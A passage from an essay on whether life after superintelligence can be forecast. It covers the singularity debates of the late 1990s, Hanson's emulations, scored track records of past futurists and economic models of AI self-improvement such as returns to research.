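He rejected the second because a useful prediction doesn't require certainty. It only has to give some outcomes higher odds than others. Before the American election of 1996, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence heavily favoured it. By this standard, someone who can rule out even a few outcomes knows something about the world after superintelligence.

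Nielsen thought the third hypothesis was backwards, because people don't yet know what the laws of physics allow and can make forecasts by finding out. Einstein's 1905 theory implies that a signal faster than light could carry messages into the past, so such signals are almost certainly impossible. A superintelligence on Earth with a branch on Mars would therefore have to wait between about six and 45 minutes for each reply, depending on where the planets were. In 1982 physicists proved that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. They used only facts known since the 1920s, so existing theories may imply more limits that no one has found yet.

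Mathematics provides limits too. Nielsen's example was Succinct Circuit Value, the problem of working out what an enormous logical circuit outputs from a short description of it. A few hundred symbols can describe a circuit with 2^300 parts, or about 10^90, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Mathematicians have proved that no method lets an ordinary computer solve every case quickly. Nielsen added that this holds for quantum computers as well. Most experts believe that, but the proof doesn't cover it.

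Drexler's exploratory engineering used the same kind of knowledge to work out what future machines could do, while Nielsen used it to work out what they could not. Both approaches leave much open. The speed of light rules out a reply from the nearest star in under eight years, but we can't use it to predict whether a superintelligence would send a message there. Nielsen admitted that his limits might not be the interesting ones, and he was unsure whether anyone could say much about future politics or economies.

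Vinge had once suggested that after a singularity, any goal that people could state and measure would be attainable. He conceded that Nielsen had found clear goals that would be unattainable. But he warned another commentator that some barriers people now consider unchangeable might turn out to be misconceptions.

### A surge, or the end of the familiar world

Max More, a philosopher and a founder of the Extropian movement, expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that even a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, most of which would move slowly. Firms had used computers for decades before their productivity visibly improved, because they first had to reorganise their work. He expected change to be faster than people were used to, but thought institutions would continue and there would still be an economy for economists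 to study.

Finney thought that laboratories might produce new ideas much faster than society could absorb them, so that groups moving at different speeds would tear society apart. Hanson answered that people have always had more ideas than they could put into practice.

More's forecast depends on superintelligences needing the rest of the world, though he allowed for an exception if advanced nanotechnology and robots arrive first. Vinge thought it plausible that superhuman minds would soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on anyone who stayed behind. Knowledge of human institutions would then be little help in forecasting.

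Yudkowsky, then eighteen, took the opposite view to More's. He argued that forecasts about ordinary life rest on assumptions that people hardly notice, picked up from a world shaped by evolution, everyday-scale physics, and mortal creatures competing for scarce things. He believed that none of this would survive superintelligence. He wrote that a basketball in flight uses septillions of possible computing elements to trace one simple curve, and that a superintelligence would find a better use for them. He therefore proposed that anyone with an opinion about life afterwards test it by imagining programming the argument into a machine that had no human assumptions. Asked what life would be like, he answered "Mu", a Zen reply that rejects the question.

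The test is a good one, and it weakens some forecasts that looked safe. The Roman's prediction that people would still bury their dead depended on people continuing to die. His prediction about borrowing was safer, since any being that wants something before it can pay for it has a reason to borrow. That reason lasts only if something stays scarce, and the matter and energy within reach of a superintelligence would be finite. The test therefore helps separate better forecasts from worse ones, but Yudkowsky used it to reject nearly all of them.

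Yudkowsky also made specific predictions about minds that he considered beyond prediction. He was confident that superintelligences would discover what is truly good and act on it, and that if they exterminated people, they would have compelling reasons. His view assumes that moral truths exist and that any sufficiently intelligent mind will obey them, which Bostrom's park-bench machine would not do. Yudkowsky gave up that view within a few years and came to see superintelligence as a grave danger. Even in 1998 he was less consistent than his "Mu" suggests, because *Singularity Analysis* (Yudkowsky, 1998) offered a series of "educated guesses" about life after the singularity.

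His best contribution to the email discussion was a parody of the Bible, in which the singularity appears to each man "after the profession of he who saw it". The mathematician finds it self-referential and therefore unknowable, and the economist expects a fast but knowable change like earlier ones. Yudkowsky, who loves intelligence, exalts it above everything else. Most contributors did argue from their own field, and hardly anyone but Vinge changed position during the two weeks.

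### Predicting the winner but not the moves

By 2007 Yudkowsky had a more careful position. His post for MIRI divided singularity thinkers into three schools, called Accelerating Change, the Event Horizon and the Intelligence Explosion. LessWrong, a forum he founded, links them to Kurzweil, Vinge and Good respectively. In its strong form, the Event Horizon school argues by analogy with chess. Someone who knew where Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, would move next would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and the school argues that someone who knew what a superhuman mind would do would likewise have to be as intelligent as that mind.

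In blog posts published in October 2008, Yudkowsky accepted this argument but denied that it makes the future unknowable. If a friend drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city, he can't predict each turn, but he is almost sure that they will arrive. Similarly, a spectator who can't predict any of Kasparov's moves can be confident that Kasparov will beat an amateur.

Chess ratings put numbers on this. If one player's rating is D points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score per game is

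E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half.

| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

A chess player rated 400 Elo points above an opponent should score about 91 points in a hundred games. A position in the middle of a game typically allows thirty or forty moves, and even if only three were sensible each time, forty moves would give about 10^19 possible sequences. A spectator can't tell which of them the stronger player will choose, but can still forecast the result because nearly all the sequences that a strong player would choose against a weak one end in a win.

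It also needs conditions that chess supplies and the world may not. Both players want to win, and the spectator knows it. An equally skilled grandmaster who wanted to lose would produce the opposite result. The rules are fixed, so neither player can invent a new piece or bribe the referee. The players start with equal forces, and the formula no longer applies if the stronger one begins without a queen. The ratings come from many earlier games against known opponents, but nobody has a comparable record for superintelligences. Finally, greater skill has to be able to improve the result. At noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could do no better than draw against a careful player, and some real problems may have similar limits.

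The forecast also gives little detail. Someone who knows that White will win a chess game doesn't know how long it will last or which pawns will still be on the board. People who ask about life after superintelligence mostly want to know what will happen to them, which is more like asking whether a particular pawn will survive than asking who will win.

The argument therefore supports predicting that if a superintelligence wants something, and physics and its resources allow it, it will probably happen. This prediction is useful to someone worried about a machine with the wrong goals, and Yudkowsky mainly used it that way. In late 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky debated the future of AI at length online, and Hanson continued to trust economics more than general reasoning about powerful minds.

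### The Age of Em

*Is a singularity just around the corner?* (Hanson, 1998) had already treated explosive growth as a question of investment. In the slow growth people are used to, returns are modest and impatience limits how much people invest. If some technology made returns high enough, only the world's total wealth would limit investment, and growth would be far faster. Historical trends suggested that this switch would happen in about a century and a half.

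Hanson's book *The Age of Em* (2016) describes in great detail the world after one possible switch. He assumes that within about a century, engineers will scan individual human brains finely enough to run working copies on computers, and that they will do this before anyone writes software of comparable ability. He calls the copies ems, short for emulations. An em thinks and feels like the person it came from, so economics, psychology and sociology should still apply to it, and Hanson avoids having to predict incomprehensible minds.

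Much of the forecast follows from cheap copying. Once a firm can copy a good worker for the price of some hardware, competition drives wages down to about the cost of running that hardware. Firms will copy the most productive people, so most ems will descend from a few hundred humans. A typical em will run about a thousand times faster than a person. At that speed, a signal that crosses 10,000 kilometres in a thirtieth of a second seems to take half a minute, so ems who work together will crowd into a few very dense cities. The economy will double about every month. Ordinary people will be unable to compete for jobs and will live on their investments if they can. The era may last only one or two calendar years, and Hanson doesn't try to predict much beyond it.

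In response to the book, the economist Bryan Caplan, a colleague of Hanson's, argued that firms would select ems for obedience much more strongly than Hanson supposed and would end up with something like devoted slaves. The blogger Scott Alexander found Hanson's picture too normal. He thought the competition that filled the world with copied humans would then strip them of whatever their work didn't require, until little that was human remained. Both critics accepted Hanson's starting point for the sake of argument and used the same kind of reasoning about incentives, but reached different conclusions, which suggests that ordinary social science can't yet determine what a world of ems would be like.

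Muehlhauser (2012), in a chapter on the intelligence explosion, refused to tell detailed stories about the future because a story made of many probable steps is improbable as a whole. Twenty independent claims that are each 90% likely have only a 12% chance of all being true. Hanson expected his analysis to be usefully informative in at least 30% of futures that met his main assumptions, and in at least 10% of all futures, but he didn't claim that the whole picture was likely. His forecasts also don't all depend on one another, so wages could fall as he describes even if he is wrong about the cities.

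The assumption that ems will come first looks much weaker in 2026 than it did in 2016. In 2024 researchers published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is still not a working copy. Meanwhile, AI systems not copied from brains have learned to do many kinds of skilled work. This removes most of the support for Hanson's predictions about ems' friendships, habits and family ties, which depend on ems having human minds. His argument about wages requires only workers who can do nearly every job and are cheap to copy, so it would also apply to AI systems that met those conditions.

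### If no singularity comes

In September 1998 Vinge gave the email list a rough ranking of what he expected, which Finney and colleagues included in their selection. He ranked first a very sudden arrival of superhuman minds. He ranked second the possibility that there would be no singularity, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity.

He summed up this second possibility in what he called Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law: the best that software can achieve grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. If E is the effectiveness of software, H the power of hardware compared with some early machine, and k a constant, then E = k log H. Raising H from 10^6 to 10^12 doubles E, and raising it to 10^24 doubles E again. If hardware power doubles every two years, the first step takes about forty years and the second about eighty. Vinge stressed that he was not proposing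 this as a true principle, and he had no measure of effectiveness to test it with.

Vinge named a sign to watch for. If engineers went on specifying software exactly, he would bet on the Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable methods borrowed from biology, a singularity was more likely, and in ten or fifteen years people might best describe the most powerful systems in animal terms. Fourteen years later, in 2012, an artificial neural network won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and methods that train networks instead of writing out rules soon took over AI research. The forecast was good, though loosely worded. Yet the sign has not clearly separated the two futures, because something like the Counterpoint also appeared in the new methods. Researchers at OpenAI reported in 2020 that multiplying the computing power behind a language model by ten reduced its prediction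 error by only about a tenth.

In a 2007 talk to the Long Now Foundation, which encourages thinking over thousands of years, Vinge still considered a singularity the most likely non-catastrophic future, but he sketched three alternatives. In "A Return to MADness", named after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, a new arms race between great powers ends in a war that might kill nearly everyone. In "The Golden Age", a phrase he took from the biologist Gunther Stent, progress levels off while people become prosperous and peaceful. In "The Wheel of Time", civilisation repeatedly collapses and recovers. He thought humanity could not rely on avoiding disaster for thousands of years in one place, so he recommended building self-sufficient settlements in space.

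Vinge's three scenarios include no superhuman minds, and he described them in terms of familiar things such as weapons, population and energy. They are easy to picture because he assumed that technical progress would stop or that disasters would keep undoing it. But Popper's argument applies to these scenarios too. If people of ordinary intelligence kept inventing at today's rate for a few thousand years, they would make many discoveries that nobody in 2007 could have described, and any of these might make all three scenarios wrong.

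## 2002 to 2022: checking old forecasts against what was invented

Vinge's three scenarios can't be checked for a long time, but many people wrote down what they expected by about 2000, and a few readers have since scored those forecasts. Their results are relevant to the objection that inventions nobody imagined do most to shape the future, although the scorers measured something slightly different.

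### A hundred innovations by the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) asked eight people with experience in science and industry to judge the list. Each independently rated every forecast from 1 ("Bingo") to 5 ("What?"), and a forecast passed if its average rating was 2 or lower. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* that about 45 of the hundred passed.

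The judges gave their best ratings to the forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers and satellite television, and their worst to those of human hibernation, cheap missile defence and digging with nuclear explosives.

Albright also sorted the forecasts into nine fields. About 80% of those in computers and communication had come true, compared with 50% or less in each of the other fields. He argued that these technologies were already getting steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. That is plausible, but a hundred forecasts split among nine fields is only about eleven per field. If every forecast had a 45% chance of coming true, the chance that at least one field of that size would have nine or more successes by luck would be about one in eight.

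Computing was also the field that most exceeded the forecasts. The economist John Kay observed in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998) that Kahn and Wiener had expected far more change in materials, transport, medicines and ways of living than occurred. Someone extending the trends of 1966 would have expected too little only in electronics. A judge can mark "pervasive business use of computers" as correct without considering how much else computers went on to do.

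Kahn and Wiener were also much too confident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of the estimates behind their list. Muehlhauser considered a milder reading of this remark but rejected it because of their second list, which contained 25 less likely innovations, including "true" artificial intelligence. Kahn and Wiener would have bet on these at odds between five to one against and five to one on (probabilities of 17% to 83%), so they must have thought everything on the main list was more than 83% likely.

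Hines, a futurist who had worked with Albright, later graded the same hundred forecasts and tried to be strict. He judged that 49% had clearly come true and another 25% had come close.

### Four scores for Ray Kurzweil

Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) contains many predictions for 2009. He later graded 108 of them himself, counting 89 as entirely correct and 13 as essentially correct, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*.

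Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford, wanted a more independent result. For *Assessing Kurzweil* (2013), he divided Kurzweil's predictions into 172 statements and found nine volunteers, who made 531 assessments. He allowed Kurzweil two extra years and told the volunteers not to give vague statements the benefit of the doubt but not to mark down obvious ones, so "Computers will get faster" would count as true. They judged 42% of the statements true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. Volunteers from a website called Youtopia judged 30% true or weakly true and 57% false or weakly false.

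The software engineer Dan Luu judged Kurzweil's predictions far more harshly in *Futurist predictions* (2022). He checked a Wikipedia list of them that one of Kurzweil's business partners had cited as evidence of 86% accuracy. Luu accepted a prediction only if it had come true as written and by the date given, and 4 of the 59 he could rate met that standard.

| Who did the scoring | Predictions | Share that came true |
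|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 108 for 2009 | 94% |
| Nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | 171 for 2009 | 30% |
| Luu | 59 for various years | 7% |

Luu also scored other well-known futurists. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3% in the half of his 1997 book that Luu read, and the business speaker Patrick Dixon did best with 10%.

### Asimov, Clarke and Heinlein

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, had argued that advanced AI could make this the most important century in history. Critics often replied that nobody can see that far ahead. To test this, he chose Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, who were famous for entertaining readers rather than for being right. The consultancy Arb Research collected about a third of their non-fiction and scored the predictions in it. The results appear in Karnofsky (2022), *The Track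 Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The table shows those for predictions at least thirty years ahead, and its last column counts every ambiguous case and near miss as wrong.

| Writer | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Right, leaving those out | Right, counting those as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

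Arb also rated the difficulty of each prediction by how far it departed from what people already believed. On the difficult ones, Asimov got 10 right and 11 wrong, Clarke 14 and 10, and Heinlein 1 and 16. In 1964 Asimov expected that by 2014 people would read documents and book passages on their telephone screens, and that only unmanned ships would have reached Mars. He also expected ground vehicles to travel a foot or two above the road. Many of Heinlein's correct predictions were that something, such as time travel, would not happen.

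Karnofsky concluded that the three had done about as well at forecasting as thoughtful people do at most things they try. Most of the predictions had no date, which is one weakness of the exercise. Arb usually gave these the average time span of the same author's dated predictions.

### Why the scorers disagree

Part of the disagreement is about near misses. Karnofsky left them out and Luu counts them as misses, a difference that changes the result by up to nine percentage points, as the last two columns above show. Vague statements cause more disagreement. Arb marked as clearly right a passage that consists only of questions about what computers might do to professional sports, which Luu would not have called a prediction.

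People can disagree about whether even a plainly worded forecast came true. Heinlein wrote in 1949 that space travel would come "not fifty years from now, but much sooner", and Arb marked this wrong. When Karnofsky posted the results on LessWrong, a reader objected, reasonably, since Yuri Gagarin orbited the Earth twelve years after Heinlein wrote. Spicer's *Automating Arb's Big Three Report* used a language model to score some of Asimov's predictions by a similar rule, and its scores matched Arb's on seven out of ten.

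The result depends on how the ratings are combined. Assessors also scored Kurzweil's 105 predictions for 2019, and 12% of their votes were "true" and 52% "false". Luu called such pooled votes meaningless because volunteers could skip whatever they liked. But 24 of the 34 assessors rated all 105 predictions, so skipping can't have distorted the total much. His objection is stronger for the 2009 predictions, which had fewer assessors, most of whom rated only part of the list. Luu instead averaged the ratings for each 2019 prediction, and only 3 of the 105 rounded to "true". But averaging pulls every rating towards the middle, and only 32 rounded to "false" by the same rule.

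None of these studies showed what an ordinary well-informed person would have scored. Armstrong thought that even a 30% success rate was much better than chance, because a random claim about the future is nearly always false. Luu replied to this sort of defence that Kurzweil's few correct predictions were mostly safe, such as the economy not collapsing, and that his bold ones, such as life expectancy rising by more than a year every year by 2011, had failed.

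Luu thought that detailed knowledge of a subject makes forecasters more accurate. He scored the programmer Steve Yegge at about 50% for nine predictions about computing made in 2004, mostly for the following five to ten years. But Luu chose his successful forecasters from memory, knowing they had done well, and he admits that this could bias the comparison. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared a larger body of American predictions with what happened and found that experts on a subject did no better than anyone else. Expertise may help with forecasts over five years but not over fifty, though neither study tested that.

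### The share that matters for the objection

All of these scorers checked what share of the predictions came true, but the objection is about what share of the important inventions anyone had predicted.

Suppose a forecaster makes 20 predictions and 10 come true, a success rate of 50%. Over the same period, 40 inventions turn out to matter, and the forecaster predicted only 8 of them, or 20%. The other two correct predictions were about inventions that made little difference.

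The two shares can even move in opposite directions. In the table, two more imaginary forecasters face the same 40 inventions.

| Forecaster | Predictions | Came true | Important inventions foreseen | Share of predictions that came true | Share of important inventions foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one above | 20 | 10 | 8 | 50% | 20% |
| A cautious one | 5 | 5 | 1 | 100% | 2.5% |
| A bold one | 200 | 30 | 24 | 15% | 60% |

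The economist Bryan Caplan is a cautious forecaster. According to Luu, he had won all 23 of his settled public bets, mostly by betting against other people's wild claims. Luu notes that this method will never predict a big change until the change is already very likely. Kurzweil, a much bolder forecaster, could have scored 7% whether he foresaw most of the important inventions of his time or hardly any.

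Albright's result also leaves out how many important innovations Kahn and Wiener missed. If 60 innovations mattered between 1967 and 2000, and all 45 of the pair's successful forecasts were among them, they foresaw 75% of what mattered. If 300 mattered, they foresaw at most 15%.

An invention that arrives later than forecast also counts differently. Kurzweil expected telephones that translate conversations by the early 2000s, and Luu marked this wrong, as would an investor who had believed it. But such telephones exist now, so for the purposes of the objection, someone had imagined them.

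### What a proper test would need

To measure the second share, a researcher would need a list of important inventions compiled by people who had not seen the forecasts. The compilers would have to choose by a rule fixed in advance, such as how much people spend on an invention or how many deaths it prevents. Otherwise they would tend to remember the inventions that make a good story about foresight or the lack of it. They would also have to wait, because people often take decades to find the main use of a new device.

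The researcher would then need a fair sample of everything people forecast at the time. Using only famous forecasts would bias the sample because, as *Taking apart the roads ahead* points out, bad predictions are often forgotten. The sample has to include false forecasts because someone who predicts every conceivable machine will foresee nearly all the important ones without giving anyone any idea which to prepare for.

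Deciding what counts as a match would be hard. "Cheap worldwide communication" fits the fax machine, the mobile phone and the internet equally well. A National Academies report defines a technology forecast as a prediction of an invention or of its timing, performance or spread, and a forecaster can get one of these right and the others wrong. The inventors and promoters of the mobile phone had plainly imagined the device, but its success surprised even some of them, according to *The manifold problems of technology forecasting*.

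Finally, the researcher would have to weight each invention by its effect, because the objection is that unforeseen inventions do most to shape the future. In the first example, 32 of the 40 important inventions were unforeseen, but the 8 foreseen ones could still have accounted for most of the change if they included something as far-reaching as electric power.

Some inventions would fail any such test because nobody could have known that people would need them. Doctors first described AIDS in 1981, so Kahn and Wiener had no reason to list the HIV drugs that have saved millions of lives since the 1990s.

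### The device and its consequences

Wise found that fewer than half of the American predictions from 1890 to 1940 had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself. *Futurism's Track Record*, an informal survey on LessWrong, similarly found that past futurists were fairly good at judging what would become possible, but too optimistic about dates and poor at foreseeing long-term social consequences.

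The motor car is the standard example, since Clarke thought it was easy to imagine the vehicle but hard to imagine car parks. But H. G. Wells predicted the effects of fast transport fairly well in his *Anticipations* of 1901. He expected it to spread cities across the countryside, until most of southern England was within reach of people who worked in London. In the same book he said he could not imagine a submarine doing anything except suffocating its crew. According to *Asimov on science fiction*, a forum discussion, Asimov later worked out that a writer in 1880 could have deduced from cheap cars that suburbs would grow, as Wells had predicted, and then that commuters would have trouble parking.

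People can foresee some consequences of an invention by asking what would happen if everyone owned it. They go wrong when the answer also depends on prices, laws and tastes. American suburbs owed a great deal to government-backed mortgages and motorways as well as to cars. Residents of Dutch cities also own cars, but their cities are full of bicycles.

In 1968 J. C. R. Licklider and Robert Taylor, both of whom directed the American defence research that led to the internet, predicted that computer networks would support communities of people with common interests, and that life would be happier for people online. They did not describe companies that offer such communities for free and sell their members' attention to advertisers, the arrangement that most of today's arguments about social media concern. The growth of the internet also surprised people in the computer industry. Bill Gates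 published *The Road Ahead* in 1995 and had to rewrite it within a year, after Microsoft reorganised its software around the internet.

The objection is therefore stronger, and harder for believers in the singularity to answer, when it concerns the consequences of devices rather than the devices themselves. Believers can point out that people have already imagined superintelligence, but people can imagine a machine without knowing what it will be like to live with it.

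### Did anyone predict the inventors?

Scaruffi (2018) makes the boldest version of the objection in *Intelligence is not Artificial*. He writes that no futurist predicted Gutenberg, Columbus, Watt, Marconi, Einstein, Fleming, Turing, Berners-Lee or the others who "truly changed the world", and that eccentrics working in garages will shape the future.

Scaruffi's claim is true of individuals, but people can foresee an invention without knowing who will make it. The chemist William Crookes described wireless telegraphy in a London magazine four years before Marconi applied for his first patent. James Watt improved a steam engine that had been pumping water out of mines for half a century. Ted Nelson had been promoting linked electronic documents for more than twenty years when Tim Berners-Lee proposed the World Wide Web. Scaruffi's claim is stronger for Einstein and Fleming, whose discoveries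 hardly anyone could have predicted.

Nuclear weapons are a better counterexample because they mattered so much. Wells based the atomic bombs in his 1914 novel on the chemist Frederick Soddy's writing about the energy in radium. In the novel, a scientist learns to release that energy in 1933, and airmen later drop bombs by hand that keep exploding for weeks. Szilard read the novel in 1932, the year before he thought of the nuclear chain reaction. He didn't yet know which element would sustain one, but he patented the idea and gave the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. He later said he knew what a chain reaction would mean because he had read Wells.

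Wells was wrong about how the atomic bomb would work, and his war ends in a world government instead of a long stand-off between two armed powers. Heinlein came closer in a 1941 story about a radioactive weapon that no country can defend itself against. Asimov counted the story as a prediction of the Cold War's nuclear stalemate.

Such cases are easy to overrate. Wells also wrote about a time machine, an invisible man and a metal that blocks gravity. Someone who searches enough old novels can find a forerunner for almost anything, and a reader in 1914 could not tell which of Wells's inventions to worry about. Szilard's foresight is more impressive because he identified the missing fact that would make the bomb possible and acted on it before anyone discovered it.

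### Technologies that change what people want

In io9's *Why the Singularity isn't going to happen*, Annalee Newitz recalls meeting a believer who said that potato chips would taste ecstatically good after the singularity. Newitz replies that the future "isn't the present on steroids", because great technologies create new problems and change what people want. Industrial machines promised an age of leisure but also produced the slums and polluted air of Manchester. Penicillin cured old diseases, but then resistant bacteria spread.

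Newitz exaggerates in claiming that penicillin left people just as vulnerable to disease, since infections kill a far smaller share of people in rich countries than they did before antibiotics. Alexander Fleming also warned of resistance in his Nobel lecture in 1945, shortly after mass production began. He could give the warning because he had the drug and could breed resistant microbes in the laboratory. Someone who only imagined such a drug in 1900 would have been much less likely to think of resistance. People can often foresee an invention's consequences only once it exists, which may be early enough to act but doesn't help someone forecasting fifty years ahead.

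The argument about wants is partly right. People still want healthy children and a long life, as Romans did, and an invention that provides either will always seem important. But technology also creates new wants. A farm labourer in 1750 who dreamed of never lifting anything heavy again would not have understood why his descendants pay to lift weights in a gym. Most of the inventions on Clarke's list would satisfy very old wants. If technology keeps creating new ones, lists like his will keep omitting the inventions that satisfy them.

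### Whether AI counts

Few inventions have been predicted as often as the thinking machine. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested in a New Zealand newspaper that machines would succeed people as the dominant form of life. Scaruffi himself lists later predictions to mock them. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that machines would do any work a man can do within twenty years, and Marvin Minsky expected in 1967 that researchers would largely solve the problem of creating artificial intelligence within a generation. Both were badly wrong about the date, but their predictions are also evidence that people imagined the machine long before it arrived.

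The AI systems of 2026 hold conversations, write software and do some kinds of research, which is much of what Simon and Minsky had in mind. No machine can yet do all the work that people do, and superintelligence remains imaginary. So AI counts against the claim that decisive inventions always come as a surprise, but it doesn't show that the later stages people have imagined will follow. Similarly, the launch of Sputnik in 1957 didn't show that cities on Mars would follow, though people had imagined those too.

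The details of a machine were harder to foresee than the machine itself. Kurzweil correctly expected neural networks to be in wide use by 2019, but wrongly expected them to run on carbon nanotubes. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noticed that his forecasts about software had generally held up better than those about hardware and biology. AI systems were producing passable poems and pictures before any robot could reliably tidy an ordinary house, although many people had expected machines to take over physical drudgery first and art last. In a story published in 1953, Roald Dahl had already described a machine that writes novels so cheaply that most English writers accept money to stop writing.

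This record gives reason to take an imagined machine seriously when it breaks no known physical law and many people are working on it. It gives much less reason to trust the predicted date, and hardly any to trust a description of life afterwards. It also blurs the line between imagined and unimagined inventions, because the first can depend on the second. People had imagined artificial minds since the ancient Greeks, but the machines that became something like them depended on the transistor, which surprised nearly everyone, and on graphics chips designed for video games. The neural network that won the 2012 image-recognition contest was trained on two graphics cards of this kind.

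## 2010 to 2026: when does self-improvement accelerate?

Good's claim that thinking machines would set off an intelligence explosion needs evidence beyond the fact that people imagined such machines long before anyone built one. Since 2010, philosophers and economists have restated his argument as premises and equations that evidence could contradict.

### Chalmers's three premises

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, split Good's argument into three premises:

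1. People will build AI at least as intelligent as an average human (equivalence).
2. AI more intelligent than any human will follow soon afterwards (extension).
3. AI as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse will follow soon after that (amplification).

Chalmers allowed centuries for the first step and decades for each of the others, which is slower than most believers expect. He also assumed that no war, decision to stop or other event would interrupt the process.

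Whether people can extend the first human-level AI beyond that level depends on how they build it. A better learning algorithm should take a trained AI past the human level, but a more exact copy of a brain won't be any cleverer than the original. Chalmers noted that ordinary reproduction has the same limitation, since getting better at it doesn't produce more intelligent children.

Amplification depends on what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every system is 10% more intelligent than its designer, the 49th generation is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the original designer. Chalmers suggested a hundredfold increase as one possible mark of superintelligence. In his example of how the thesis could fail, a 10% gain leads to only 5% in the next generation,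 then 2.5%, and so on, so that the improvements continue forever but add up to only 21%.

Milder diminishing returns could also prevent an explosion. If each generation's gain were 10% divided by the generation's number (10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on), intelligence would have no upper limit, but it would take more than 10^19 generations to rise a hundredfold. Chalmers could reply that proportionality doesn't have to hold forever, only for the fifty or so generations that lead to superintelligence.

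The thesis also assumes that intelligence is a single quantity with a natural scale. Chalmers conceded that if the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as the logarithm of the first. He therefore restated it using an ability that can be used to increase itself, such as programming, and asked which other abilities rise along with it. He considered this more plausible for scientific ability than for the ability to be happy.

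His argument contains no estimate of how long each generation takes or how hard each improvement is to find. Economists have measured something close to that difficulty in ordinary industries.

### Research that gets harder

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Bloom, Jones and colleagues treated growth as the number of researchers multiplied by how much each of them achieves. They found research effort rising and research productivity falling sharply across industries, products and firms. Keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. *Infinite Growth* (2022) reports their finding that research productivity in the economy as a whole halves every 13 years, so research effort has to double in that time to keep growth steady.

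This is strong evidence against the idea that each discovery makes the next one easier. If AI research is similar, a fixed number of equally able researchers would make slower and slower progress. But in a self-improving loop the number of researchers grows, because better software lets the same chips run more of them. Progress speeds up if that number grows faster than the work gets harder.

### Returns to research

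Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, compared these two effects. They imagined AI systems that do all AI research while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. Progress then comes only from software, such as better algorithms and training methods, so it doesn't have to wait for new factories.

The key quantity is the returns to research, r. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the cumulative research put into it doubles. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done makes software four times as efficient. One doubling of efficiency then requires the research total to grow by a factor of 2^(1/2), or 1.41, so each doubling takes 1.41 times as much research as the one before. But after each doubling the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so the next one takes 1.41/2 = 0.71 times as long. In general,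 each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| r | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings, a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 12, 34, 96, 272 | 18,000 years |
| 0.7 | 12, 16, 22, 29 | 53 years |
| 1 | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years |
| 2 | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years |
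| 3.6 | 12, 7.3, 4.4, 2.7 | 2.5 years |

When r is 2, infinitely many doublings fit into about 41 months, so the curve has a finite-time singularity. When r is 1, every doubling takes 12 months, which is exponential growth. When r is below 1, progress continues but keeps slowing.

To estimate r, Eth and Davidson compared progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science with growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software is probably improving faster than research effort is growing, which puts r above 1. In a follow-up the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of 1.2 and a range from 0.4 to 3.6. If the first doubling takes 12 months, a thousandfold gain takes two and a half years at the top of that range and longer than the history of farming at the bottom.

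The same measure, r, helps interpret the fall in research productivity that Bloom and colleagues found. From 1971 to 2014, the density of chips doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so r was about 5. For the whole economy, research effort takes 13 years to double. Productivity growing at 1.5% a year rises by about a fifth in that time, so r is only about 0.3. Ideas got harder to find in both cases, but a self-improving loop would accelerate if r were 5 and fade if it were 0.3. We therefore can't tell from the general finding which will happen in AI.

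Whether r is just above or just below 1 matters less than the theory suggests. The curve eventually reaches infinity if r is 1.1 but not if it is 0.9. But a thousandfold gain takes about 7.7 years at 1.1 and 14.5 years at 0.9, and real software may not have room to improve much more than a thousandfold.

When estimating r, Eth and Davidson measured research effort by the number of people in the field, but those people also had far more computing power for experiments each year. If the extra computing power produced much of the progress, r is lower than they estimated, and adding automated researchers without adding chips will achieve less. The model may be too cautious in another respect, because it assumes that better software provides more automated researchers but not more intelligent ones.

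### The time each generation takes

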